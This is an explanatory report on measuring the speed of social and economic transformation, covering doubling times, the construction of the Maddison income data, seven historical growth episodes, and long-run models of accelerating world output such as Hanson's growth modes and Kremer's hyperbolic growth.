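# Measuring how fast societies have been transformed

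## What it means to say that a society changed quickly

Economists and historians who study rapid social change track income per person, the share of workers on farms, the share of people living in towns and, with more difficulty, laws and organizations. By these measures, a society changed quickly if one or more of them changed greatly within a few years. In his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth*, Kuznets (1971) dated the start of modern growth to the late eighteenth century. He estimated that income per person had since grown about ten times as fast as in the centuries before, but warned that the older figures are conjecture. Claims about artificial intelligence, including that it could fit a century of progress into a decade, have made the question more important.

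### Growth rates and doubling times

Income per head is gross domestic product (the value of everything a country produces in a year) divided by population and adjusted for prices. If it grows at a constant rate *g*, then after *T* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*T*. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

ln 2 is about 0.7, and for small *g*, ln(1 + *g*) is close to *g*. This gives the shortcut in eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *The Rule of 70*, which estimates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent.

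| Growth per year | Doubling time in years | By the rule of 70 | Income after ten years, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7 | 70 | 110 |
| 2% | 35.0 | 35 | 122 |
| 7% | 10.2 | 10 | 197 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 7 | 259 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1,379 |

The shortcut is accurate enough for ordinary growth rates but less accurate at extreme ones. Rounding the growth rate causes larger errors. Kuznets put growth in the developed countries at "almost 2 percent" a year and equated this with a fivefold rise over a century. A fivefold rise requires about 1.6 percent a year, while 2 percent produces a more than sevenfold rise.

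A doubling time is another way to state a growth rate, and does not mean that the country's income went on to double. When income falls, the equivalent is a halving time, which matters for one of the cases below.

### Percent and percentage points

Changes in shares can also be confusing, because a share that falls by a constant number of percentage points does not fall by a constant percentage. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) used census records to follow American occupations from 1880 onward. They found that farmers and farm laborers fell from 41 percent of workers in 1880 to about 3 percent in 1970. The paper calls this decline steady twice, once at 4 percentage points per decade and once at 20 percent per decade.

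The farm share of workers cannot have fallen steadily in both percentage points and percent. A percentage point here is one in every hundred workers in the whole economy, whereas a percent is one in every hundred of those still farming. A steady loss of 4 points a decade would have taken away a tenth of the farm share in the 1880s, but more than half of it in the 1960s, which began with only about 7 points left. A steady loss of 20 percent a decade would have taken away about 8 points in the first decade and between 1 and 2 in the last. The paper's subtotals fit a steady loss in points, with nearly 8 lost over the two decades to 1900 and a little over 13 over the three decades from 1940 to 1970.

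The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Deming and colleagues found that sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of American employment between 2012 and 2022. Sales lost more than 15 percent of its share, so in percentage terms it shrank faster than farming did in the 1880s. In percentage points, farming shrank faster, losing about 4 points compared with 1.7 for sales. Percent is the better measure of what happened to a trade, while percentage points better show how much of the whole workforce ended up doing something else.

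### Dates, area and peak rates

Even with the units settled, an episode can look fast or slow depending on the start and end dates chosen, the area measured, and whether one reports the peak rate or the sustained average.

The choice of start and end dates distorts the measured speed of change most when one of those dates falls in a slump. In an invented country, income per head is 100 in year 0. A war cuts it to 60 by year 10. It returns to 100 in year 20, then reaches 140 in year 30 and 200 in year 40.

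| Start year | Income at start | Income in year 40 | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 1.7% | 40 years |
| 10 | 60 | 200 | 4.1% | 17 years |
| 20 | 100 | 200 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Starting the measurement ten years later, at the end of the war instead of on its eve, cuts the doubling time by more than half. Both figures are correct, and someone who lived through years 10 to 40 saw income more than triple. But part of that growth came from rebuilding things the country already knew how to make, and that part is poor evidence of how fast a country can exceed its previous best.

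Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, tried to replace judgment about start dates with a rule. An acceleration begins in a given year if income per head then grows by at least 3.5 percent a year over an eight-year window, if this growth is at least 2 percentage points faster than before, and if income at the end of the window is no lower than any earlier peak. When several neighboring years qualify, they choose the one for which a trend line that changes slope in that year fits the data best. The third condition is meant to exclude pure recoveries. The invented country fails it in year 10 because, if it recovered at an even pace, its income would be only about 86 at the end of the window.

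The rule identified 83 accelerations across 110 countries, including Japan in 1958, South Korea in 1962 and China in 1978. Japan's date is an unreliable marker of when its fast growth began. The method needs several years of earlier data, so it cannot detect a start before 1957, and Japan was already growing at 5.8 percent a year before its supposed acceleration. Fixed thresholds also miss countries that speed up gradually. SUERF's *A New Approach for Identifying Growth Accelerations* points out that the rule finds no acceleration in India since the early 1990s, despite the country's strong record, because its growth never rose by 2 points for eight years.

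Area matters because an average over a large territory dilutes changes in one part of it. Suppose a city with a tenth of a country's people doubles its income in ten years, while everyone else starts equally rich and sees no change. National income per head rises by 10 percent over the decade, a pace at which doubling would take 73 years. City residents and a national statistician could then disagree about whether the country was changing fast, even though both had the right numbers. Kuznets set aside "city enclaves" for this sort of reason when he judged how unusual the modern move out of farming was, since a small trading city may never have had many farmers.

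The pace of change in one country can differ just as sharply from the pace across the world. According to World Bank figures, income per head grew by 2.4 percent a year in the United States from 1980 to 1999, and by 1.4 percent a year across 111 countries with complete data. From 2000 to 2019, annual growth slowed to 1.2 percent in the United States but rose to 2.4 percent across the 111 countries.

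Peak growth rates can mislead. The invented country's best decade was from year 10 to year 20, when income grew 5.2 percent a year, fast enough to double in about 14 years, but all of that growth was recovery. In real countries, a peak may not last. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of their accelerations for a further ten years. In 37 of them growth stayed at 2 percent or more, in 16 it dropped below that, and in the other 16 income shrank. Jordan grew at 9.1 percent a year after 1973 and South Korea at 6.9 percent after 1962, so a ranking by peak rate would put Jordan above South Korea, even though Jordan's income fell over the following decade while South Korea's kept rising.

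Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argue in *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean* that very rapid growth tends to be brief and to end in a marked slowdown. They regard China as the great exception. In a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *US Economists Warn on China, India Growth Slowdown* (2014), they describe its run of very rapid growth as the longest ever, already three times the typical length. The average growth rate over a sustained period is therefore safer than the peak rate for comparing episodes, though the peak may be closer to what people at the time had to cope with.

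### The seven comparison episodes

The same seven cases serve for every measure, so that a change of ranking reflects the measure and not a change of examples.

- Britain, 1760 to 1860, is the conventional century of the industrial revolution, from just before James Watt's steam engine to the railway age; no break in the statistics forces either date.
- The United States, 1880 to 1970, runs from the first census in the series of Deming and colleagues to the point at which hardly any farm share was left to lose.
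- The Soviet Union, 1928 to 1940, runs from the first Five-Year Plan, the state program of forced industrialization, to the last full year before the German invasion.
- Japan, 1950 to 1973, covers the postwar boom up to the first oil shock, and both years are benchmarks in Nicholas Crafts's *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis* (1999).
- South Korea, 1963 to 1996, begins a year after the acceleration that Hausmann and colleagues found and ends just before the Asian financial crisis, in the year when, according to OECD (2020), the country joined that organization of mostly rich economies.
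- China, 1978 to 2012, begins with the market reforms and ends when annual growth in output slipped below 8 percent, after averaging about 10 percent for three decades.
- Russia, 1989 to 1999, runs from the last years of Soviet rule, with income near its Soviet peak, to the eve of the recovery that followed the 1998 default.

The choice of dates affects these averages. The Japanese, South Korean and Chinese spans each end about where growth faltered, which raises their averages, while Britain's century includes decades in which average income changed little. The spans also range from ten years to a hundred, and a shorter span has less room for slow periods. China's end date is the most arbitrary, since a later one would lower the average.

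### Frontier and catch-up growth

Britain and the United States are the frontier cases. A frontier economy already uses the best available technology and grows mainly by inventing more. The label fits the United States less well in 1880, when it was still borrowing technology from Britain, than later. The Soviet Union, Japan, South Korea and China were catching up, meaning much of their growth came from adopting technology already used elsewhere. Russia in the 1990s was behind the frontier and losing ground, as other countries have. Stokey, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a growth model meant to cover countries that seemed to be catching up and then declined for long periods.

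Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* describes growth at the frontier separately from the spread of growth to other countries. At the frontier, the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 2 percent a year over the long run, doubling every 35 years. Countries behind the frontier can grow much faster because the machines, the methods and some of the institutions already exist elsewhere. China averaged about 7 percent a year over some forty years, according to eCampusOntario, doubling every decade.

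Such a rate can't last indefinitely, because a country that draws level with the leader has nothing left to copy. A country that starts at a tenth of the leader's income and grows at 7 percent while the leader grows at 2 draws level in about 48 years. Most fast growers slow down long before then. *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited, Part 2*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses "catching up" only for countries that have spent at least 15 years above 35 percent of the leader's income. This report uses the phrase more broadly, to include countries like China, which was still below that line in 2012.

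South Korea's rapid transformation is good evidence of how much change a society can absorb within one working life, but weak evidence of how fast an economy can grow once it has to invent new technology rather than borrow it. People who cite the East Asian cases often infer the second from the first. Kuznets saw this problem in 1971. Growth had accelerated in many developed countries over the previous two decades, and he asked whether science had expanded what was possible or those countries had merely become better at achieving it. He left the question open. He also doubted that copying was simple, because the borrowing country's institutions have never had to work with the new technique, and the results can be surprising.

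### Rival views of speed

People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about what to measure. Many economists measure the growth of income, since income sums up what a society can produce. Others measure the movement of people between kinds of work and between places, since that is how most people experience change. A third group looks at how fast a society remakes its institutions, meaning the formal rules, organizations and settled customs that govern how people deal with one another. Still others look at the gap between the pace of change and the pace of adaptation, a view associated with Karl Polanyi, who argued that the rate of change can matter as much as its direction.

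Kuznets thought the first three measures normally move together. In his account, new technology raises productivity more in some industries than in others, and richer households spend their extra money in different proportions than before. Workers therefore have to change occupation and often move to a city, and families, firms and the state change as well. If he was right, the choice among these three measures should make little difference over a long enough period. Russia after 1989 does not fit his account easily, because its institutions changed very quickly while its income fell.

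He also saw why rising income might fail to settle the fourth question. Growth lowers the relative position of one group after another, including farmers, small producers and landowners, even when everyone's absolute income rises. It also makes old skills less valuable and uproots people from the countryside. The standard national accounts of his day left out those costs, along with some of the gains of city life. He called the whole process a "controlled revolution" and thought it could continue only where a country resolved the resulting conflicts without lasting damage to its political fabric.

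## Income doubling times as the measure of speed

Income per head is a strong candidate for the main measure of speed because it combines very different kinds of change. A country may build railways, drain its fields and learn to spin cotton by machine in the same decade. National accounts use prices to combine miles of track and tons of yarn into one total, because they have no other common unit. The total also rises when people move from poorly paid to better paid work.

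Income figures also cover more countries and longer periods than the alternatives. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) covers 169 countries up to 2022, a few of them over many centuries. Income is also associated with things that people value for their own sake. On average, people in richer countries consume more, live longer and spend more years at school. Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues (2018), in *Rebasing 'Maddison'*, note that income usually correlates closely with broader measures of welfare, which count health, leisure and inequality. They also warn that income measures an economy's capacity to produce, which can differ from its people's living standards. In Qatar, for example, income per head is well above what households consume.

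### How the Maddison Project builds its figures

Most long-run comparisons of income rely on one dataset, which the British economist Angus Maddison assembled. Economic historians at Groningen and Utrecht have extended it since his death in 2010.

Calculating income doubling times starts with a growth series for each country. Data for recent decades come from official national accounts, and earlier data come from historians' reconstructions, which Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024) lists country by country. For example, Stephen Broadberry and co-authors supply the data for Britain from 1700 to 1870, and Harry Wu supplies the data for China from 1952.

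Next they fix each country's income level in a benchmark year, in a common currency. Market exchange rates would make poor countries look poorer than they are, because haircuts, rents and other things that nobody trades across borders cost less there. The project uses purchasing power parities instead, which are conversion rates at which a given sum buys the same goods everywhere. Then it projects backwards:

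income in year *t* = income in the benchmark year × (growth index in year *t* ÷ growth index in the benchmark year)

Suppose a country's income per head was $10,000 in 1990, and its growth series shows growth of 2 percent a year over the previous century. That implies an income of $1,380 in 1890. If growth was really 1.8 percent a year, income in 1890 was $1,680, so correcting the growth rate by 0.2 percentage points raises the estimate of early income by more than a fifth.

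For many countries the early records are too sparse even for this, so historians use a shortcut described by Broadberry and Zhai (2025) in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*. Farm output equals *r* × *c* × *N*, where *r* is the ratio of food produced to food consumed, *c* is food consumption per head and *N* is population. Historians estimate *c* from wages and prices, using evidence from later periods on how people's spending on food responds to each. Total output is then farm output divided by (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of output from outside farming. Historians use the share of people living in towns as a proxy for *s*.

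A series built this way rises when towns grow, so it can't serve as independent evidence that income and urbanization move together. The seven comparison episodes don't have this problem, because Britain's records are detailed enough for Broadberry and co-authors to reconstruct output sector by sector, and the other six are recent enough for historians to estimate output more directly.

The data are uneven. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* counts only 11 European countries with Maddison figures for 1750. In a chapter for the OECD, Bolt and van Zanden grade their data by region and date. They rate the data for western Europe "moderate" in 1820 and the data for eastern Europe no better than "moderate" in 1920, but rate the data for every region "high" from 1950. The starting figures for Britain and the Soviet Union are therefore less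 reliable than those for Japan, South Korea and China.

### What a change of benchmark alters

Maddison used 1990 as his benchmark year. Better price surveys have appeared since, above all the 2011 round of the International Comparison Program, which collects prices around the world. A third method, borrowed from the Penn World Table database, uses many surveys, each for its own period.

Bolt and van Zanden used all three methods to estimate incomes before 1940 and compared the results with independent studies of countries' relative incomes at the time. The 1990 benchmark accounted for 65 percent of the variation in those studies, and each of the other two for about 57 percent. About 1 percent of the estimates from the 1990 benchmark fell below the income needed to stay alive, compared with 1.8 percent with 2011 prices and 2.6 percent with many surveys. Because oil was expensive in 2011,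 projecting back from that year makes Iraq appear to be the richest country in the world in 1820.

According to Bolt and van Zanden, an older and weaker survey does better because relative prices drift, so even an excellent survey misleads more the further it is from the period in question. Estimates can differ widely. In the 2018 database, one series puts Swiss income per head in 1872 at 67 percent of the American level, and another puts it at more than 150 percent.

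The choice of benchmark affects growth within a country much less. Switching from the 1990 to the 2011 benchmark multiplies a country's whole series by one number. If the later survey cut the invented country's 1990 income from $10,000 to $7,700, its 1890 income would fall from $1,380 to $1,063, and growth would still be 2 percent a year. The multiple-benchmark method does not preserve growth rates, because each new survey rescales some years more than others. Bolt and colleagues advise against using it to calculate growth and supply a separate series for that purpose.

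However, growth rates in the current database are not entirely free of benchmark effects. As Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) explains, the 2023 release uses 1990 price levels up to 1990 and 2011 price levels from 2011. To join the two, the compilers add a constant correction to each country's annual growth between those years. The 2011 survey lowered China's estimated income by 23 percent, which, spread over 21 years, takes roughly 1.2 percentage points off growth each year.

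The other exception concerns Britain and the United States. A direct comparison for 1907 to 1909 put American income 26 percent above British income, and the compilers adjusted one country's series to fit. They identify it as the American series in their OECD chapter but as the British series in the documentation of the 2023 release. It was probably the American series, because American income from 1870 to 1973 doubled every 37 years on average in Maddison's original figures and every 42 years in the revised ones.

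### Growth and doubling times of the seven episodes

The figures below come from the edition before the 2023 release, which has the same benchmarks. For each episode, they use the years in that edition's tables closest to its start and end. Incomes are in dollars with the purchasing power of a US dollar in 2011.

| Episode | Years measured | Income per head, start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
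|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1766–1860 | 2,879 to 5,086 | 0.6% | 114 years |
| United States | 1880–1970 | 6,256 to 23,958 | 1.5% | 46 years |
| Soviet Union | 1929–1940 | 2,209 to 3,417 | 4.0% | 17 years |
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 3,062 to 18,226 | 8.1% | 9 years |
| South Korea | 1960–1995 | 1,548 to 19,089 | 7.4% | 10 years |
| China | 1980–2010 | 1,930 to 9,658 | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Russia (all former Soviet republics) | 1990–2000 | 10,989 to 8,194 | −2.9% | none; halving time 24 years |

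Britain's income did not double during the century conventionally dated as the industrial revolution, while Japan's nearly sextupled in 23 years. Of the six cases in which income grew, the two at the technological frontier grew most slowly, as one would expect if copying technology is quicker than inventing it.

Japan's growth looks faster because the measurement starts after the war had cut income per head by more than a third from its 1940 level of 4,882. Measured from 1940 to 1973, the doubling time is 17 years, about the same as the Soviet Union's. But recovery can't explain the whole boom, since Japan was well above its prewar level by 1960 and still grew by 8.4 percent a year from then until 1973. Recovery doesn't distort the Soviet figure in the same way, because income in 1929 was within about 2 percent of its 1913 level. South Korea's growth was unusually even, at about 7.2 percent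 a year up to 1973 and 7.6 percent afterward.

The Chinese growth rate here is lower than the official 10 percent, which measures total output. Subtracting population growth of about 1 point leaves 9 percent per head and a doubling time of 8 years. The database also uses Wu's estimates of output growth, which are generally lower than the official ones. The benchmark correction lowers the rate further; without it, growth over these thirty years would be about 6.4 percent and the doubling time 11 years.

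Backward projection gives some reason to side with Wu. If China's income per person was $9,658 in 2010 and had grown 9 percent a year, it would have been about $730 in 1980. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty, which is meant for a country's poorest people rather than its average citizen, is $694 a year in the same prices. Bolt and van Zanden found that the official growth rates imply incomes too low to survive on from 1890 to the early 1950s. But the fault could lie in the 2011 price survey. If it understates China's income in 2010, faster growth no longer implies impossibly low incomes in the past. The evidence can't narrow the doubling time much beyond a range of 8 to 13 years.

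### Russia in the 1990s

Russia's income fell, so the table gives a halving time instead of a doubling time. The 24 years shown is probably too long, because it covers all the former Soviet republics and includes the benchmark correction, which lowered China's measured growth but raised theirs. The region's income in 2008 was 11 percent above its 1989 level in Maddison's original figures, compared with 49 percent above its 1990 level by 2010 in the revised ones. In Russia's national accounts, output in 1999 was roughly two-fifths below its 1989 level, a loss of about 5 percent a year, which gives a halving time of about 14 years.

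Russia's income fell by 5 percent a year, a faster change than the Soviet Union's growth in the 1930s. Ignoring the sign and treating Russia as a fast case makes some sense for measuring how much people had to adjust to, but not for measuring how fast a society acquired new abilities, because losing a factory is not the reverse of gaining one. The size of the fall also doesn't show how much else changed. Russia was replacing its laws, property system and political order at the time, but a famine or a lost war could have reduced income as much while leaving all of those in place.

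Economists also dispute the fall itself. Anders Åslund, in *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (2001), argued that Soviet statistics had counted goods that nobody wanted, and that post-Soviet statistics missed much private business. If he is right, Russians lost less than the figures suggest, and the difference between the 1989 and 1999 figures partly reflects a change in counting methods.

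Income in the former republics doubled between 2000 and 2010, which matches South Korea's pace. Much of that growth only returned income to its 1990 level, so a ranking by best decade would place the region high partly because its income had collapsed first.

### The shrinking industrial revolution

Economists have greatly lowered their early estimates of British growth. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962), found a marked acceleration in the late eighteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992), cut the estimated rate by more than half. The Maddison figures now follow a later reconstruction, *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), by Broadberry, Bruce Campbell and colleagues.

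| Growth of income per head per year | Deane and Cole | Crafts and Harley | Broadberry and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780 to 1800 | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% (from 1766) |
| About 1800 to 1830 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Doubling time at the second rate | 44 years | 139 years | about 350 years |

The last figure depends partly on the choice of 1830 as the end point. The same series grew by 0.5 percent a year from 1800 to 1850 and by 1.2 percent a year from 1830 to 1860.

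Most of the difference between the first two columns comes from weights and price indices. Cotton and iron grew much faster than farming, building and most crafts. If a sector that grows by 6 percent a year makes up 30 percent of output and everything else grows by 1 percent, total output grows by 2.5 percent. If the fast sector makes up only 10 percent, total output grows by 1.5 percent. Crafts and Harley concluded that earlier work had given cotton too large a share.

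An economy whose income per head grows by 2 percent a year is changing only slightly faster than Britain did in the early nineteenth century according to the 1962 figures, but four times as fast according to the 1992 figures. Anyone comparing the speed of a later change with that of the industrial revolution therefore needs to say which estimate they are using.

The revision also changed what historians think was unusual about Britain. Broadberry and Zhai describe growth after 1700 as the continuation of a rise that began in the fourteenth century, in short bursts separated by long pauses. Other countries also had bursts of growth but lost the gains, while Britain mostly kept them. From about 1700, Britain's population and income per head grew together, whereas earlier gains in income per head had often come from a fall in population. The population more than doubled between 1760 and 1860,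 so total output grew much faster than the 0.6 percent rate for income per head.

Some historians thought the revision had gone too far. In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992), Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued that national totals hide what happened in the industrial regions and miss much of the work of women and children. The regional objection applies to any national average and doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, since Lancashire may have been transformed in a generation even if Britain as a whole was not.

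### How long fast growth lasts

The best-known list of sustained fast growers is in *The Growth Report* (2008), by the Commission on Growth and Development, a group of policymakers and economists. It includes 13 economies whose total output had grown by at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more since 1950: Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. At 7 percent a year, total output doubles in 10 years, but if population grows by 2.5 percent a year, output per head grows by only about 4.4 percent and takes 16 years to double. Only six of the 13 had reached high incomes by the time of the report.

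Fast growth is evidently easier to start than to sustain. Broadberry (2013), in *The BRICs*, reviews Hausmann and colleagues' findings on what caused the accelerations they had identified. Changes of political regime helped predict accelerations, and moves toward autocracy did so more strongly than moves toward democracy. This effect disappeared when they required an acceleration to last 17 years instead of eight. Favorable shifts in world prices tended to produce growth that faded, while domestic economic reforms tended to produce growth that lasted. But together these factors explained little of the variation, and Hausmann and colleagues concluded that most accelerations had causes specific to the country.

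Barry Eichengreen and co-authors, whose 2011 work Broadberry also reviews, studied when fast growth slows. They looked for countries where growth of at least 3.5 percent a year over seven years fell by 2 percentage points or more, and left out countries with incomes below $10,000 in 2005 prices. Slowdowns typically came when income reached about $17,000, or 58 percent of the leading country's level. Broadberry prefers the percentage because a fixed dollar threshold makes little sense over half a century in which the leading country keeps growing. The slowdowns coincided with weaker growth in efficiency rather than with less investment or fewer workers, as one would expect when a country runs out of farm workers to move into other jobs and foreign technology to copy.

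Japan fits this account fairly well. In 1973 its income was 69 percent of the American level and had been growing by 8.1 percent a year. Growth then averaged 3.0 percent a year from 1973 to 1990 and 0.8 percent over the following twenty years, so the doubling time rose from 9 years to 24 and then to 89. South Korea's income had reached 48 percent of the American level in 1995, and it grew by 3.0 percent a year from then to 2018.

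China does not fit this explanation. Its official growth rate began to slip soon after 2010, when its income was about a fifth of the American level and it still had a great deal left to copy. Pritchett and Summers offer another explanation, in which a slowdown can come at any income level. Growth in one decade predicts growth in the next only weakly, so the fastest growers in any period were partly lucky, and luck doesn't persist. The two explanations give the same prediction for Japan but different ones for a country that is still poor, so China's next few decades will be a better test than anything in the existing record.

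The comparison episodes have the same selection bias. Japan, South Korea and China are in the table because their growth lasted. They show that a doubling time of about ten years can persist for a generation, but provide very little evidence of how likely that is.

### New goods, price weights and averages

William Nordhaus raised the most damaging objection to long income series in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He measured the price of light itself, whereas statisticians had measured the prices of candles, lamp oil and bulbs. In 1800 an ordinary worker needed more than five hours to earn 1,000 lumen-hours from tallow candles, about as much light as a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. By 1992 earning the same amount took less than a second. Conventional price indices left out nearly all of this change because they recorded changes in the price of each device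 but not the saving when people moved from one device to the next. Nordhaus estimated the error for light at roughly a thousandfold over the two centuries, or about 3.6 percentage points a year.

Light is an extreme case, and most of what people bought in 1800 was food, clothing and shelter, which changed much less. But if price indices overstated inflation by 1 percentage point a year across the whole economy, true growth would be 1 point higher in every episode. Britain's doubling time would drop from 114 years to about 43, and Japan's from 9 years to 8. The ranking would stay the same, but Japan would be five times as fast as Britain instead of 13 times.

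An error that differs between countries could distort the comparison more. It might well be larger in catch-up economies, where households acquired electric light, refrigerators and television within a few years of each other. If so, the ordinary figures understate the gap between slow and fast episodes. Nobody has measured the error well enough, for enough goods, to know whether the figures understate or overstate that gap.

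The choice of price weights matters most for the Soviet Union. For example, an economy might make 100 loaves of bread at 1 ruble each and 10 tractors at 10 rubles each. Ten years later it still makes 100 loaves, but it makes 50 tractors, and mass production has cut the price of a tractor to 2 rubles. With the same accurate counts of loaves and tractors, output grows 11.6 percent a year at the early prices, from 200 rubles to 600, and 5.2 percent a year at the late prices, from 120 rubles to 200.

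Something very close to this happened in the Soviet Union. Abram Bergson, in *The Real National Income of Soviet Russia since 1928* (1961), found that total output grew by nearly 12 percent a year from 1928 to 1937 at 1928 prices, but by only about 5 percent at 1937 prices. The doubling time was either 6 years or 14. Bolt and colleagues describe the same difficulty in comparing two countries, since both can be valued at either country's prices. Neither choice is better justified, so a common solution is the Fisher index, which is the square root of the product of the two answers. For the bread and tractor economy, it gives 8.4 percent.

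The Maddison series shows Soviet income per head growing by 5.7 percent a year from 1929 to 1937, much nearer to Bergson's lower figure. The lower figure seems better for comparisons with market economies, because at 1928 prices a tractor is valued as the rare luxury it was before the country could mass-produce it. A planner can then raise measured growth simply by building more of the goods that used to be scarce.

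Another problem is that income per head can double while most people gain little. In Britain, wages lagged behind output for decades. The usual reply is that income per head measures an economy's capacity and that distribution should be measured separately. That is reasonable, but for most of these episodes the measures of distribution are much weaker than the average. The Soviet Union put a growing share of its output into steel, machinery and arms, and economists still disagree about whether households gained at all. Bergson found that consumption per head was hardly higher in 1937 than in 1928, while Robert Allen, in *Farm to Factory* (2003), argued that it had risen substantially.

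## World output over the very long run

One view of history holds that the largest transformations are those after which humanity as a whole kept growing at a faster rate. This has happened at least twice in the last 10,000 years, with farming and then with industry. By this standard, even Japan's postwar boom was a small event, because it was largely catch-up growth. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* supports this view by plotting world output from two starting dates. Growth of a few percent a year looks normal on the chart that starts in 1950, but it appears as a near-vertical climb at the very end of the chart that starts in 5000 BC. Britain's growth from 1760 to 1860 was slow, but it came in the middle of the change to industry.

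People who take this view measure total output. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, and better farming mainly fed a larger population, so income per head would miss nearly all of the early progress. For the same reason, an estimate of world output in ancient times is little more than an estimate of population.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treats history as a series of exponential curves. Hanson started with data from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had combined population estimates with a rule for inferring income per head from population growth. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones, partly from genetics, which gave him 54 data points over two million years.

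Each mode in Hanson's model grows at its own constant rate. The faster ones start tiny and take a long time to overtake the slower ones. He chose the starting sizes and doubling times that minimized the squared gap between the logarithms of the model's output and the data. With logarithms, an error of 10 percent counts equally in the Stone Age and in 1990.

Simply adding the curves together worked well with four of them, but one, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognizable way of life. It seemed to be there only to smooth the path from farming to industry. So Hanson also tried combining an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

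(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and a smaller one makes the change gradual. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. His explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

| Mode | Doubling time, four curves added | Doubling time, three curves blended | Became the largest part (blended) | Growth in output due to the mode (blended) |
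|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 590-fold |

The blended version fits slightly better, and Hanson preferred it. But the world economy has never come close to doubling in 6.3 years. He explained this by placing the late twentieth century partway through a long transition. In that case growth should have kept rising, but it slowed after the 1970s.

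Hanson estimated how fast a further mode might grow by comparing the speeds of the earlier ones. Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. For a third ratio, he compared the hunting economy with the maximum size of animal brains, which had doubled roughly every 34 million years. The hunting economy doubled about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time for the next mode of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively.

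The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on only three ratios and one of them isn't about output. The estimate of the next doubling time also depends on the choice of curve, and the same reasoning applied to the four added curves gives estimates from 18 days to four years. Hanson first announced the idea in a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, where he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In his December 2000 revision, he wrote only that the data "weakly" suggest one measured in days.

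Hanson's dates are even less reliable. If the industrial mode had ended after multiplying output as much as hunting or farming did, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting each mode's growth only while it was the largest mode moves the date to 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted the blended model to data ending in 1900, the doubling time for industry barely changed, at 6.4 years, but the date when industry takes over moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of timing.

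### One continuous acceleration

The rival reading does without modes. Kremer (1993) built it on the fact that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. A larger population has more ideas, better techniques feed more people, and the still larger population has ideas faster. If *y* is the size of the world's population or output and *g* is its growth rate, then

*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If *B* is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Kremer's estimates for population were between 1.0 and 1.2.

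For any *B* above 0, *y* reaches infinity on a finite date, because each doubling takes 1/2^*B* as long as the one before. With *B* at 1 and a first doubling of 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125 years, and the total never passes 2,000 years. The time remaining at any moment is 1/(*B* × *g*), or 100 years if the growth rate *g* is 1 percent and *B* is 1. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a version of this for population in 1960 and set the date of infinity, evidently as a joke, at Friday, 13 November 2026.

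In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano listed each doubling of world output since AD 1. He used De Long's figures without the allowance for new goods that De Long based on Nordhaus's work.

| Doubling ended in | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it took | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

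Christiano argues that rapid acceleration is common if history is measured in doublings of world output instead of years. About half of the doublings belong to the periods around the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the change through those periods was gradual. The doublings then stopped getting shorter. The most recent, from 2000 to 2019, took 19 years, about as long as the one that ended in 1960.

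David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, produced the most careful statistical version of this reading in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman added random shocks at every moment. Each shock affects all later output, so a plague or an early invention can move the takeoff by centuries. His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 prices. He estimated *B* at 0.55, which makes each doubling take about 68 percent as long as the last.

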